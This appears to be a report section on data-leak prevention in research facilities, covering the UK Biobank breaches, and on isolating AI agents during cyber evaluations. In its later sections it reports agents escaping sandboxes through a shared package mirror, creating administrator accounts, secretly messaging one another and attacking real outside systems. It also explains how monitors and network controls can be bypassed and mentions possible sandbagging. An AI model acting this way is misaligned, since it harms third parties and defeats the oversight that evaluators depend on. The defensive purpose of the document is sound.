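The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* gives the case for fixed rules, although OpenSAFELY uses a principles-based approach. Everyone can see what fixed rules allow, checkers apply them consistently, and nobody needs specialist training. Software can also apply them, and a researcher with a deadline will find it harder to pressure a checker who has no discretion.

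The case for principles is that a fixed rule can block useful results and still fail to protect people. Green and colleagues give the example of a ban on cells of 0 per cent in their Eurostat report. The ban would stop a researcher from reporting that nobody in a group had a college education, but not from reporting that 37 per cent left school without qualifications and the other 63 per cent with school qualifications only, which reveals the same thing. Green and colleagues add in their 2024 guide that services with fixed rules all make informal exceptions, so they still need trained checkers and may treat researchers unequally. By 2020 most European research data centres described themselves as principles-based, with France an exception.

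Felix Ritchie, who helped define the distinction, is an author of both works, and their argument relies more on operators' experience than on any count of mistakes under each approach. Principles seem better suited to research because no rulebook could anticipate every analysis. But they require checkers who can recognise a harmless exception and researchers who tell the truth when they ask for one. According to the 2024 guide, it is reasonable to assume that researchers are not falsifying results or hiding data in their files, but a facility could not assume the same of an AI agent under test.

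Under either approach, checkers sort statistics by mathematical form to save time. A linear regression coefficient, such as the average rise in pay with each year of schooling, depends on everyone in the data and hardly ever reveals anything about one person. Checkers can release it after a quick look. A table or an average could expose someone, so they have to examine the actual numbers.

### The checker at work

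Checkers are usually facility staff, and in British TREs two of them typically review each output, which practitioners call the "four eyes" model. The guide by Green and colleagues recommends that the second checker review only outputs the first has passed. This saves time but may make the second checker overconfident. If each checker independently missed one disclosure in 20, both would miss only one in 400, but a second checker who trusts the first adds much less protection.

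Some countries and institutions work differently. In 2020, the European Central Bank and Sweden left disclosure control to the researchers, according to a report by Green and colleagues. Denmark checked all outputs from inexperienced researchers and a random selection from the rest.

Most requests are routine. Green and colleagues borrow a classification from management research, in which "runners" are ordinary tables and regressions for which simple rules are enough. "Repeaters", such as a scatter plot, need some human judgement. "Strangers" are rare and need a statistician, who may then write a new guideline. "Aliens" are requests that the service doesn't handle, such as one to export raw records.

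The Honest Broker Service's *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026) cover health and social care records in Northern Ireland. They require researchers to give the counts behind every graph, with at least ten people for each point or bar, and to submit the graph as a flat picture with no data attached. Staff investigate any hidden content, such as a hidden spreadsheet tab or text in the same colour as its background, as a possible breach. They will not release certain file types, including JSON (a common format for structured data) and digital map files, because they can't check them fully.

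The Service allows up to 20 working days to clear final outputs, and five for conference abstracts. In their guide, Green and colleagues advise against long limits because response times tend to rise to whatever the service has promised. They would prefer a service to set a short limit and tell the researcher within that time if an unusual output needs longer.

Nobody seems to know how often checkers make mistakes. The guide finds little evidence or agreement on how to measure a service's performance. It suggests recording, among other figures, the number of outputs that one checker missed and another caught. It also says that genuine research outputs carry very little risk to begin with, but that there is good evidence that researchers make mistakes when services rely on them to protect confidentiality. A facility with no known breach may therefore have careful checkers, or it may just have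 received harmless outputs.

### Letting software check first

Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO) was a publicly funded British project that built software to do the first check. Its *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) reports that checking one output should take minutes, but that researchers at some facilities can wait ten days.

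A researcher using the software works in her usual statistical language and adds a short prefix to her commands. The software runs the threshold and dominance tests as it makes each table, while it still has access to the records behind the cells. It marks the result green if it finds no problem or has already fixed one, amber for a possible problem and red for a definite one. A facility can also have it suppress unsafe cells automatically. In one illustration, a table shows that only one Asian man in an area has had a heart attack, and the software marks it red. The researcher sees the mark immediately, so she can redesign the table or write a justification for an exception before a human checker decides.

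The project consulted TRE staff and two panels of members of the public. They expected faster and more consistent checking, but there was also concern in the public engagement that checkers might concentrate less on outputs marked green. The statement's signatories agreed that facilities should test any such system thoroughly before adopting it and monitor the error rates of both people and software. A person would still review every output, although a facility could use one checker instead of two. The statement gives no figures for time saved or disclosures caught. A year later, Green and colleagues noted in their guide that such tools were not yet in operation.

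The software is most clearly useful for running the dominance test, which people tend to skip. It helps less with differencing, because someone still has to decide which earlier outputs to compare. A person also has to review unfamiliar kinds of output.

### Why trained models are hard to release

Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* why a checker would struggle with a trained model, the kind of output that ONS keeps inside. A person can read the hundred coefficients that a large statistical model might have, but a machine-learning model can have millions of parameters, usually in a file that is unreadable without software.

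Some of these models contain confidential records. For example, a support vector machine, which learns to sort records into categories, keeps some of its training records because it needs them to classify new ones. A researcher could therefore export patients' data without realising it, and a checker might not be able to tell the data from the rest of the model.

A model can reveal some of its training records even if it doesn't store them. In a membership attack, an attacker uses the model's behaviour to test whether a known person was in the training data. In a model inversion attack, they try to recreate the data by searching for records that would have produced the same model. Attackers can sometimes do this by sending the model inputs and studying its predictions, and having the full model gives them more information. Similar attacks are possible in theory against ordinary regressions,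 but Ritchie and colleagues consider the practical risk negligible.

They take deliberate theft more seriously for models than for tables. Smuggling out a few numbers in a table achieves little, but a whole medical image or genome is valuable, and researchers have shown that people can hide data among a model's parameters. TRE managers have no clear method for finding such data.

Checkers also have no agreed standard for how much leakage is too much. If an attacker can recreate a blurred version of a patient's scan, it is unclear whether that counts as a disclosure, even though a doctor might recognise an unusual tumour from it. Computer scientists tend to ask how often an attack succeeds, whereas data owners worry that someone might merely believe they had identified a patient. According to the guide by Green and colleagues, specialists broadly agree on which models are definitely safe or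 unsafe, but most models probably fall in between.

Facilities that do allow exports can reduce the risk by accepting models only from their most trusted researchers, requiring differential privacy during training, or asking an outside specialist to review the model and the code that produced it. The recipient can also run the model behind an interface that limits and records queries, which is safer than handing out the file. Safe Researcher Training tells researchers to describe the model and its destination when they first apply, before training anything. Detailed review is practical because a project that exports dozens of tables will probably export only one finished model.

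## How research data environments have been breached

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 British volunteers. It removes names, addresses and NHS numbers, then lets approved researchers around the world study the rest. In April 2026, people took records off its research platform and advertised them on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank did not then have an output check, which is the last barrier between confidential records and the public. Its breaches are unusually well documented because its board ordered an investigation and UK Biobank (2026) published the findings within two months.

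For most of its history, UK Biobank did not run a trusted research environment (TRE). From 2012 it sent researchers files to analyse on their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure, not share it, and delete it when the project ended, usually after three years. In 2021 UK Biobank opened a cloud platform to researchers, mainly because genome sequences were too large to download. In mid-2024 it made the platform the default for all other data, with some exemptions.

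UK Biobank listed a measure under each of the Five Safes, but the ones under settings and outputs would not stop a file from leaving. Under settings it listed the contract, and under outputs it listed its staff's review of researchers' publications, which happens after the results have left.

### Records published by accident

Journals often require researchers to publish the code behind a result, usually on a public site such as GitHub. Some researchers using UK Biobank data uploaded participants' records along with their code. UK Biobank first noticed this in 2022, when it had the researcher remove the file and reminded everyone of the rules. It found more cases as more journals asked for code. By March 2026, when the Guardian reported on the problem, UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally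 published online*, one file listed hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants.

The Guardian also tested whether someone could find a particular person in the data. A participant gave its reporters some details of her health, and they matched these to UK Biobank's records. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, UK Biobank's chief executive replied that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because she had supplied the details herself. He also said there had been no data breach, and that UK Biobank had no evidence of anyone identifying a participant against their will.

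The first argument seems weak, because relatives, colleagues and employers often know when and why someone went into hospital, and they could run the same search without asking her. The lack of known cases is some comfort, but a person who looks up a neighbour has no reason to tell UK Biobank. The later investigation found a lack of hard evidence about the risk of re-identification and recommended commissioning research on it.

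UK Biobank responded to the uploads with compulsory training, a tool for checking code before publication and a daily automated search of code sites. These measures should make accidental uploads rarer and exposures shorter, although anyone can copy a file before the search finds it. The investigators preferred the more basic remedy of getting rid of researchers' local copies, since data that never leave the platform can't be uploaded by mistake.

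### Records offered for sale

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, an Alibaba marketplace where consumers sell to each other. Staff searched the site and examined more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that were already public, but three seemed to offer individual participants' records.

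The first listing advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced the data to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead investigator said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and listed them. Tongji Hospital gave a similar account of another listing, involving a temporary employee.

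In the remaining case, identifiers in a screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But when that hospital's investigator obtained the seller's dataset, UK Biobank found that it had supplied the data to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. By June, nobody had explained how the Chao-Yang project's identifiers got into the advertisement.

The platform blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank had supplied. Researchers could download files they had made, because they needed their results for publication, and nobody checked the contents of those files first. UK Biobank believes that the sellers modified the supplied data and exported them this way. UK Biobank told users in its training and written policy not to do this.

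UK Biobank knew about the gap and spent much of 2025 specifying an automated output check, which it started to buy in February 2026. According to the notice on the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026), the system would reduce the risk of "advertent and inadvertent data breaches". UK Biobank had agreed to keep family doctors' records off the platform until the check was ready. It estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

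*Trust without safeguards*, an opinion article from BMJ Group, calls UK Biobank an outlier. It argues that researchers are not experts in disclosure risk, so mature data services have someone else review results before release. UK Biobank's large number of users made that review expensive, but that doesn't explain why it allowed unreviewed downloads in the meantime. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Collins told researchers that when the platform reopened, they would at first be unable to download any results. UK Biobank could have imposed the same restriction in 2024, though researchers would have found it very inconvenient.

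UK Biobank's monitoring missed all three listings. UK Biobank was already paying a firm to search the internet and the dark web, and the company running the platform sent alerts about unusual downloads, but only after they had happened. An independent risk expert who reviewed the case concluded that UK Biobank might not have found out without the email. The investigators did not say when the exports took place. After the incident, UK Biobank obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024, but warned that they might be incomplete.

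Within three days of learning of the incident, UK Biobank had notified the privacy regulator and written to three institutions, and within a week Alibaba had removed the listings. But the full board heard only on 21 April. Many participants learned of the incident from the news on 23 April, when *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (Murray, 2026) made it public. The last letters to participants went out on 7 May.

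UK Biobank closed the platform on the day of the statement and told researchers to expect it back in early May. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in mid-November that an outside security firm had cleared the platform, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health data. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, refers to a staged reopening. Under new controls described in UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, downloads will have to pass through an airlock, and uploads from untrusted sources will face similar limits.

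The investigators judged that UK Biobank had contained the incident, partly because they believed that nobody had bought the data, but that belief is hard to verify. In the Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), Murray explained that UK Biobank could not be entirely sure what the listings had contained. A contractor working for UK Biobank and the Beijing investigator each obtained a separate set of participants' records through a listing, so other people may have done so too.

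### Copies that nobody can recall

Closing the platform did not affect the files that researchers already had. UK Biobank had let about 1,500 institutions download data before August 2024. About 700 institutions with expired contracts had failed to confirm that they had deleted their data. About 200 others had exemptions from the download ban, and about 1,200 unfinished projects could lawfully keep their copies for up to another year.

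UK Biobank had relied on annual reports in which each institution declared that it was following the contract. These declarations were self-reported and made only once a year, although UK Biobank's investigators describe them as a "real-time mechanism" for oversight. The contract also gave UK Biobank the right to audit deletion, and the investigators now want it to do so, starting with the riskiest cases.

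In the Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that institutions would get no further access until they proved they had deleted the data. An institution can show that it has wiped a disk, but it can't prove that nobody kept another copy. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the case to argue that oversight should continue after a project is approved. They also want audit logs tied to an institution that answers for what its users do with the data. This would help with current projects but not with files that left years ago.

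In July 2026, the British government published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, guidance on how organisations should give approved users access to this data. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) notes that the guidance focuses on the Five Safes framework. UK Biobank was already using that framework when the breaches happened, so the guidance will help only if it is strict about which controls satisfy the framework.

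### An open release in Australia

In August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published medical and pharmaceutical claims for about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, in a file that anyone could download. The department had encrypted the numbers that identified patients and doctors. This well-known case is often mentioned alongside breaches of secure facilities, but it did not involve a secure facility.

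Within weeks, Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne worked out how to recover the doctors' numbers. They told the department, which withdrew the file. In 2017 they showed that patients could be identified too, without breaking the encryption. Someone who knew a few facts about a person, such as the dates of an operation or a birth, could search for the one record that matched. Australia's privacy commissioner later found that the department had broken privacy law.

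Officials wrongly judged that removing names and encrypting numbers made the Australian file safe to publish. Because the release was open, no other safeguard could make up for that error. UK Biobank could at least suspend its users and, because it gives each project different participant identifiers, trace a stolen file to a project. Every copy of the Australian file was the same, and the department had no list of who held one.

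### What caused the breaches

| Cause | Case | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved users' mistakes | Records uploaded with code | Keeping records off researchers' own computers |
| Misuse of an approved account | Records listed for sale | Checking every exported file; stopping people from using colleagues' logins |
| Copies outside the facility | Downloads that institutions never confirmed deleting | Not allowing downloads |
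| Error at release | Australian claims data | Asking outsiders to attack the file before publication, or restricting access |

The table includes no outside attacks. UK Biobank asked some news outlets to correct reports that it had been hacked. Its investigators found that hacking played no part, but they recommended a security review because other health organisations had been attacked. The open route for results was part of UK Biobank's design for the platform, not a misconfiguration.

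### Do mistakes outnumber malicious acts?

TRE specialists commonly say that accidents outnumber deliberate misuse. They rely largely on operators' experience, such as the report by Desai and colleagues that most errors by academic users are honest. A simple count of UK Biobank's record is consistent with the claim. There were at least 80 takedown notices for accidental uploads, compared with three sale listings and one anonymous allegation that a Chinese training company was misusing participants' records. That is a ratio of roughly 20 to 1, although a notice is not quite the same as an incident.

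Accidents are much easier to find, though. An accidental upload is on a public site, often under the researcher's own name, and UK Biobank searched those sites every day. A thief tries to avoid notice, and UK Biobank found the three listings only because a stranger emailed it. Deliberate misuse could be as common as accidents only if accidents were about 20 times as likely to be found. The difference could be that large, given how UK Biobank learned of the sales.

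Official figures can also leave out most breaches. IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reported that NHS trusts had investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred 409 of them, or 14 per cent, to the privacy regulator. These were hospital records rather than research data, and trusts need not refer breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk. According to the University of Dundee's *National Safe Haven*, British accreditation rules call for research facilities to have written policies on major incidents and breaches of confidentiality. A facility can have such policies without publishing what went wrong.

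Dividing breaches into mistakes and malice also leaves out people who knowingly break a rule because it is inconvenient. UK Biobank's investigators describe researchers who used data for purposes beyond their approved project, and institutions that ignored reminders to confirm deletion. This kind of rule-breaking can help a thief, for example when someone lends out a login. The investigators did not establish whether the account holders at the two hospitals had done this, but if they had, they may well have thought of it as a favour to a colleague.

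The specialists are probably right about the number of incidents in ordinary research facilities, but that number is a poor guide to the harm. One accidental upload exposed 400,000 people's diagnoses, and one seller offered records on all 500,000 participants. A facility that planned only for the more common kind of breach would have been unprepared for the second case.

### Sanctions and no-blame reporting

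Sanctions are meant to make researchers careful by threatening something they value, usually their access to data. Penalties for a whole institution also give its managers a reason to supervise their staff. UK Biobank banned the individuals and institutions it held responsible for the sale listings, and its investigators recommended considering wider sanctions. The privacy regulator's criminal investigators are looking into whether someone outside UK Biobank committed an offence. Collins has warned researchers that posting participants' data alongside code is a material breach of contract and that UK Biobank will impose sanctions for it.

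It is too early to know whether these penalties work, because the platform was closed for months after UK Biobank announced the bans. The earlier record is not encouraging, since the contract already forbade sharing and selling the data, and in March Collins had promised to cut off researchers or institutions that failed to protect it. At two of the hospitals, the people who exported the records had no access of their own to lose because they weren't registered on the projects.

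The heaviest penalty, a suspension of access, affected researchers who had done nothing wrong. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers to announce the suspension, and it stopped analyses that were already running. Some researchers worried about missing thesis deadlines. UK Biobank later promised to extend every project by six months.

No-blame reporting is based on the idea that people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. A facility promises not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest error, so that it can limit the damage and fix the cause. The promise does not cover deliberate breaches. American aviation has had such a scheme since 1976, under which pilots who quickly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme receives a great many reports, but how many accidents it has prevented is harder to show because flying has become safer for other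 reasons too.

Both people who alerted UK Biobank in April did so anonymously, which suggests that they feared the consequences. A facility needs a safe way for people to report problems, especially when its own monitoring misses them. The threat of sanctions for accidental uploads may make researchers check their code more carefully, but it also gives someone who discovers a mistake a reason to delete the file and say nothing. Treating prompt confession leniently and concealment severely would reduce this problem.

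### When one leaked item is enough

The measurable damage from UK Biobank's breaches has so far been limited. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants it could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. The data did not include names, and a buyer would have needed other information to identify anyone. A workable pathogen protocol would be dangerous without being combined with other information, and nobody could recall it once it leaked. Monitoring, takedown notices and bans all take effect after a file has left, so an AI evaluation facility would have to rely much more on preventing files from leaving.

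UK Biobank blocked the original files from leaving its platform, but people got the data out by making new files. Hazardous outputs from AI evaluations are also new files, so restrictions on input files would not cover them. A file's name or a user's description of it would not show that it was safe, so someone has to examine each file before it leaves, or the facility has to keep it.

The number of people with access also matters more. Suppose one user in 10,000 would sell dangerous material. If each person's honesty is independent of the others', the probability that a group of n people includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. That is 94 per cent for the 28,582 researchers UK Biobank emailed and 0.2 per cent for a team of 20. Real teams are not random samples, and vetting should lower the risk further, but good vetting cannot easily make up for a thousandfold increase in users.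 Even a small team needs logins that colleagues cannot borrow.

UK Biobank's project identifiers would be worth imitating. Staff could give each authorised reader a slightly different copy of a transcript, then trace a leaked copy to its recipient. This would mainly deter insiders, since a thief could reword a text more easily than disguise half a million medical records. As in the Beijing case, tracing a file to a project may not reveal who took it.

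Copies held outside the facility are the hardest problem to fix after a breach. An evaluation facility could avoid this problem by having partners work with the material on site or through a locked-down workspace, instead of sending them files that they promise to delete. If the facility can't yet check outputs reliably, it can block exports while work continues inside, as UK Biobank decided to do after the breach.

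## Isolating agents that write and run exploit code

Blocking every export would have stopped the people who took records off UK Biobank's platform, but it would not contain an agent that attacks other computers over a network. In a cyber evaluation, the agent typically gets a command line, hacking tools and a target such as a simulated company network. It keeps trying attacks until one works or its budget runs out, so its exploit code runs inside the facility before anyone has read it. Evaluators have to build the computing environment so that this code can reach only the machines they set up as targets.

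### Keeping the model apart from its commands

A language model only produces text. When it writes a command, a program called the runner passes it to a computer and returns the output. In Inspect, the open-source testing framework from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the runner sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. *Sandbox Network Isolation*, from the non-profit evaluator METR, describes the same separation on Hawk, the platform METR uses. The runner holds the credentials for calling the model, and the sandbox has neither those credentials nor the address of the service. An agent that took full control of its sandbox would therefore find nothing there that it could use to start more copies of the model.

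The runner remains exposed because it has internet access and has to read the sandbox's output. AISI expects that agents might one day use that output to attack Inspect's code. A badly written tool can also bypass the sandbox. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, in the Inspect documentation, tool calls run in the main evaluation process, so developers have to send risky work such as shell commands to the sandbox. METR disables an Inspect option that would run an agent's commands on the runner, alongside the runner's credentials.

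### Containers, virtual machines and hosts

The sandbox is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container gives a program its own files and a limited view of the computer, which keeps an agent from deleting the host machine's files by accident. But the container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it, so one kernel flaw can be enough to escape the container. An ordinary container is therefore a weak barrier in a test of how well an agent exploits such flaws.

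METR offers two stronger kinds of sandbox. One uses gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host, so an exploit written for the host's kernel reaches the substitute instead. The other is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and to get out it needs another flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine.

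These protections have drawbacks. In one of METR's configurations, the virtual machine records every program before it starts, which cut a test loop from about 410 program starts a second to 35. None of the hardened options works with graphics processors, so METR lets tasks that need them run in ordinary containers. It advises users to compensate by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely or using dedicated machines.

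If an agent reaches the host, the damage depends on what else is there. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that the company ran its tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to sensitive internal systems or customer data. That protected Anthropic, but not the three outside organisations whose systems its models broke into over the internet.

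### Networks and credentials

By default, a METR sandbox can reach only a name lookup service and the other containers in the same run. It can't contact another run's sandbox or the internal addresses where cloud machines obtain credentials. This stops an agent from moving from machine to machine through the facility. On some of METR's virtual machines, the software that enforces the network rules runs outside the machine, so even an agent with full control of the machine can't loosen the rules.

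When a task needs the internet, METR can route requests through a proxy, a relay that forwards them only to approved sites. The proxy normally allows fetching but not uploading, and logs what it forwards. The agent can still send information out, because it chooses some of the text in each request for a web page. Some model providers also run tools such as web search on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR tells users to treat enabling such a tool as granting internet access.

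Some tasks need a password, for example to download private data. METR's proxy can add the password after the request has left the sandbox, so that the agent never sees it. The agent could still see it if the website repeats the request back, so operators have to limit the password to particular pages. This method also doesn't stop agents from finding and using passwords that other people have left exposed online, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

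An agent can learn a lot even from inside a restricted sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which staff cut off a coding agent called OpenClaw from everything except internal proxies for reaching language models, then asked it to find out where it was. The agent identified AISI and inferred an employee's full name from a username in the network settings. One request to a proxy returned more than a thousand model names, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. It did not escape, but human attackers also begin by gathering this kind of information.

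### Services that several runs share

Agents often need to install software. A facility can supply it from a package mirror, an internal server with copies of public software libraries, like those SATRE allows in TREs. OpenAI used one in its research environment, partly to reduce direct contact with the internet. But the mirror was connected to the internet, unlike the sandboxes, and OpenAI's models escaped the sandboxes by taking it over. Because a mirror is part of the boundary, evaluators have to defend it as carefully as the sandbox.

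A shared service can also connect runs that evaluators meant to keep separate. OpenAI's agents used the same login for the mirror and left messages there for one another. Besides weakening security, this undermines the test, because the score of an agent that has read another's findings no longer measures what that agent can do alone.

Making the mirror read-only would help, but two runs can still communicate if one can see traces of the other's requests, such as a list of recent downloads. Copying the necessary packages into each sandbox beforehand is safer, as is giving each run its own disposable mirror with no internet connection. OpenAI removed its mirror from the environment. But staff must then predict what an agent will need, which AISI says is hard. Any other service that two runs can reach, such as a scoring server or the proxy to the model, needs the same scrutiny.

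### Destroying the environment

Deleting the sandbox after each run removes malicious files and altered settings, so the next agent starts from a clean copy. METR rejects any task whose settings would delay the shutdown by more than 30 seconds.

Deleting a sandbox doesn't remove anything the agent left outside it. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created outside their sandboxes. Deletion can also destroy evidence, so the logs have to be stored elsewhere beforehand. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers retaining evidence as well as shutting down unwanted activity.

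### Matching isolation to the test

AISI's toolkit, released in 2025, has three plugins for building sandboxes. The first runs groups of containers with Docker. The second supports more complex environments with Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. The third runs virtual machines with Proxmox for high-risk tests. AISI helped METR, Apollo Research and the American government's testing centre adopt these tools.

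A protocol that comes with the toolkit helps evaluators choose how much isolation they need on three scales.

- **Tooling:** which tools the model has, and whether it can run code.
- **Host:** how hard it is to escape to the machine underneath.
- **Network:** which other systems it can contact.

The more capable the model and the higher the stakes, the more secure the sandbox has to be. A quiz about malware needs no tools, so host and network isolation hardly matter. A test of ordinary programming might need only a container with no network. A test of attacking a company's systems needs a simulated network and, if the model is good at hacking, virtual machines. AISI wants technical leads and senior managers to settle these choices case by case.

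Separate scales are useful because strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test that ran agents in virtual machines with open internet access. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, but some used the internet to act against real people. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

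Evaluators who match isolation to a model's capability must set the level of isolation before the test has shown how capable the model is. They can assume that a new model is considerably better than its predecessor until the results show otherwise.

METR uses two levels, standard and strict. At the strict level, Hawk will not start a run if a required control is unavailable. This matters when evaluators are in a hurry, because they could easily miss a control that had silently failed to load. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the company, which tests models for AI developers, typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

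### When two controls count as two

Suppose a sandbox and a firewall each fail in one run out of 100. If they fail independently, both fail in one run out of 10,000. But if half of each one's failures have a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password that opens both, they fail together in about one run out of 200, so the second control only halves the risk. Even the figure for independent controls is too low, because an agent searches for weaknesses and may get thousands of attempts.

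Checks can fail together because of the same piece of software, account or mistaken belief. Anthropic and Irregular could each have noticed that a supposedly sealed test had internet access, but neither did because of a misunderstanding between them, so involving a second organisation did not add a second check.

METR documents a dependency of this kind in its own system. The runner can change the network rules for its sandboxes, so an agent that took over the runner could remove those rules. METR's restrictions on which kinds of container can start don't have this weakness, because the cluster's control software enforces them and METR assumes the runner may be hostile. OpenAI now puts high-risk tests behind two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider infrastructure. It is also adding controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own limits.

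Monitoring can provide another independent control if the agent can't tamper with it, but it is difficult in cyber tests because the agent is supposed to be hacking. Irregular found that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A monitor that caught every incident but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other runs would raise at least 100 false alarms for each real incident. Monitoring is easier in a sealed environment, where any attempt to contact an outside address is suspicious, whatever the agent's task.

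### How much internet access a test needs

| Arrangement | What the agent can use | Main remaining exposure | Effect on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disconnection | Only what is in the environment at the start | The facility's own machines, and files that people carry out | Largest loss, unless staff stock the environment well |
| One-way transfer inward | Material that staff send in during the run | Harmful files coming in | The agent can't browse or interact with websites |
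| Approved destinations only | Named sites, through a proxy | Data hidden in requests; flaws in the proxy or the approved sites | Some loss, depending on the list |
| Open access | The whole internet | Any person or system online | Closest to a real attacker's position, but the agent may find the answers |

Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) thought full disconnection might now be essential for the models with the strongest cyber abilities. One-way transfer is slightly more permissive and can use a data diode, a hardware link with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. A proxy that only fetches pages still sends out a request for each one, so it is not truly one-way. A library of saved web pages comes closer, provided it doesn't fetch missing pages live.

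A sealed test may understate what an attacker could do with the model, which is the argument for allowing more access. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) notes that real attackers usually have full internet access, and that missing a dangerous ability could distort a high-stakes decision. For example, a developer might release the model with too few protections. Irregular likewise considers controlled access critical for some scenarios. An unusually empty environment may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested, and AISI warns that an agent that recognizes a test could deliberately underperform.

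How much a sealed test understates the danger depends on what attackers use the internet for. Staff can copy documentation, hacking tools and reports of known flaws into the environment. They can't copy in live targets, leaked passwords or people to deceive, but evaluators have no right to use real ones and would have to simulate them anyway. Realism is therefore mostly a reason to stock the sealed environment well. It is a reason to allow live access mainly for material that staff couldn't foresee, and staff could approve individual requests for that during the run.

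Open access can also distort the result in the other direction, because a model that finds the answer online may get a score that overstates its hacking ability. OpenAI's models went online to look for solutions to their tasks. Evaluators could estimate both effects by giving models harmless tasks of similar difficulty with and without internet access. CSIS recommends that evaluators disclose the limits of their tests, since safe tests can't fully reproduce real networks.

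Open access now seems very hard to justify for a highly capable model with its safeguards off. AISI used to grant open access by default in cyber tests but now requires staff to make a case for it.

### Checks before a run

Staff should work from inside the finished sandbox and test every route out, including direct connections, shared services, tools run by the model's provider and any link to a partner's systems. The configuration shows only what someone intended, so reading it is not enough. Hawk doesn't yet test for escape routes automatically, so METR tells users to inspect the final list of permitted addresses before a sensitive run. It also advises them to try one small run first.

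Evaluators need to repeat the tests because OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for such gaps continuously. NIST, NSA and CISA also want operators to verify and strengthen containment before they resume work after an incident. Evaluators should also record which runs had internet access. When Anthropic searched its past tests for such runs, it initially missed a set that included a fourth incident.

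Evaluators need to check the names of fictional targets just before each run. Irregular checked an invented company's name when it built a test, but missed a little-known website with the same name, and models attacked that site. Someone can also register a matching name after the check. Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, such as .test and .example, that nobody can register, although an agent may recognise them as artificial. An evaluator who wants a realistic name can register the domain first. Invented software packages need the same care, because an agent with internet access could publish a real package under an unused name.

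Staff should also confirm that each task has a solution the agent is allowed to use. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's models were taking in July 2026, has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. These unsolved tasks are 22 per cent of the total but made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. At AISI, faulty instructions led some agents to believe that they could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. Other agents at AISI misbehaved even with the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the misbehaviour.

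A person or a script should complete the task in the final environment, after staff have locked down the network, because the lockdown can make the task impossible. If a Hawk user leaves a necessary site off the strict list, the agent's connections fail but the platform reports no error. When nobody can know whether a solution exists, as in a search for undiscovered flaws, evaluators can accept "no solution found" as a legitimate answer and limit how long the agent keeps trying. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the unauthorised exchange of messages, but a tight limit may hide what a model could eventually do.

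Finally, evaluators should tell the agent truthfully which systems are in scope and instruct it to stop if it reaches any others. Anthropic's prompts wrongly told its models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look. The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the simulation, at least at first. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure fell to less than 1 per cent of the usual rate when it used the system prompt and surrounding software from its coding product. Clear instructions are easy to add and seem to work well, but they can't replace isolation. If one run in ten would otherwise attack out-of-scope systems, a hundredfold reduction still leaves about ten such runs in a batch of 10,000.

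## Three failures of containment in 2026

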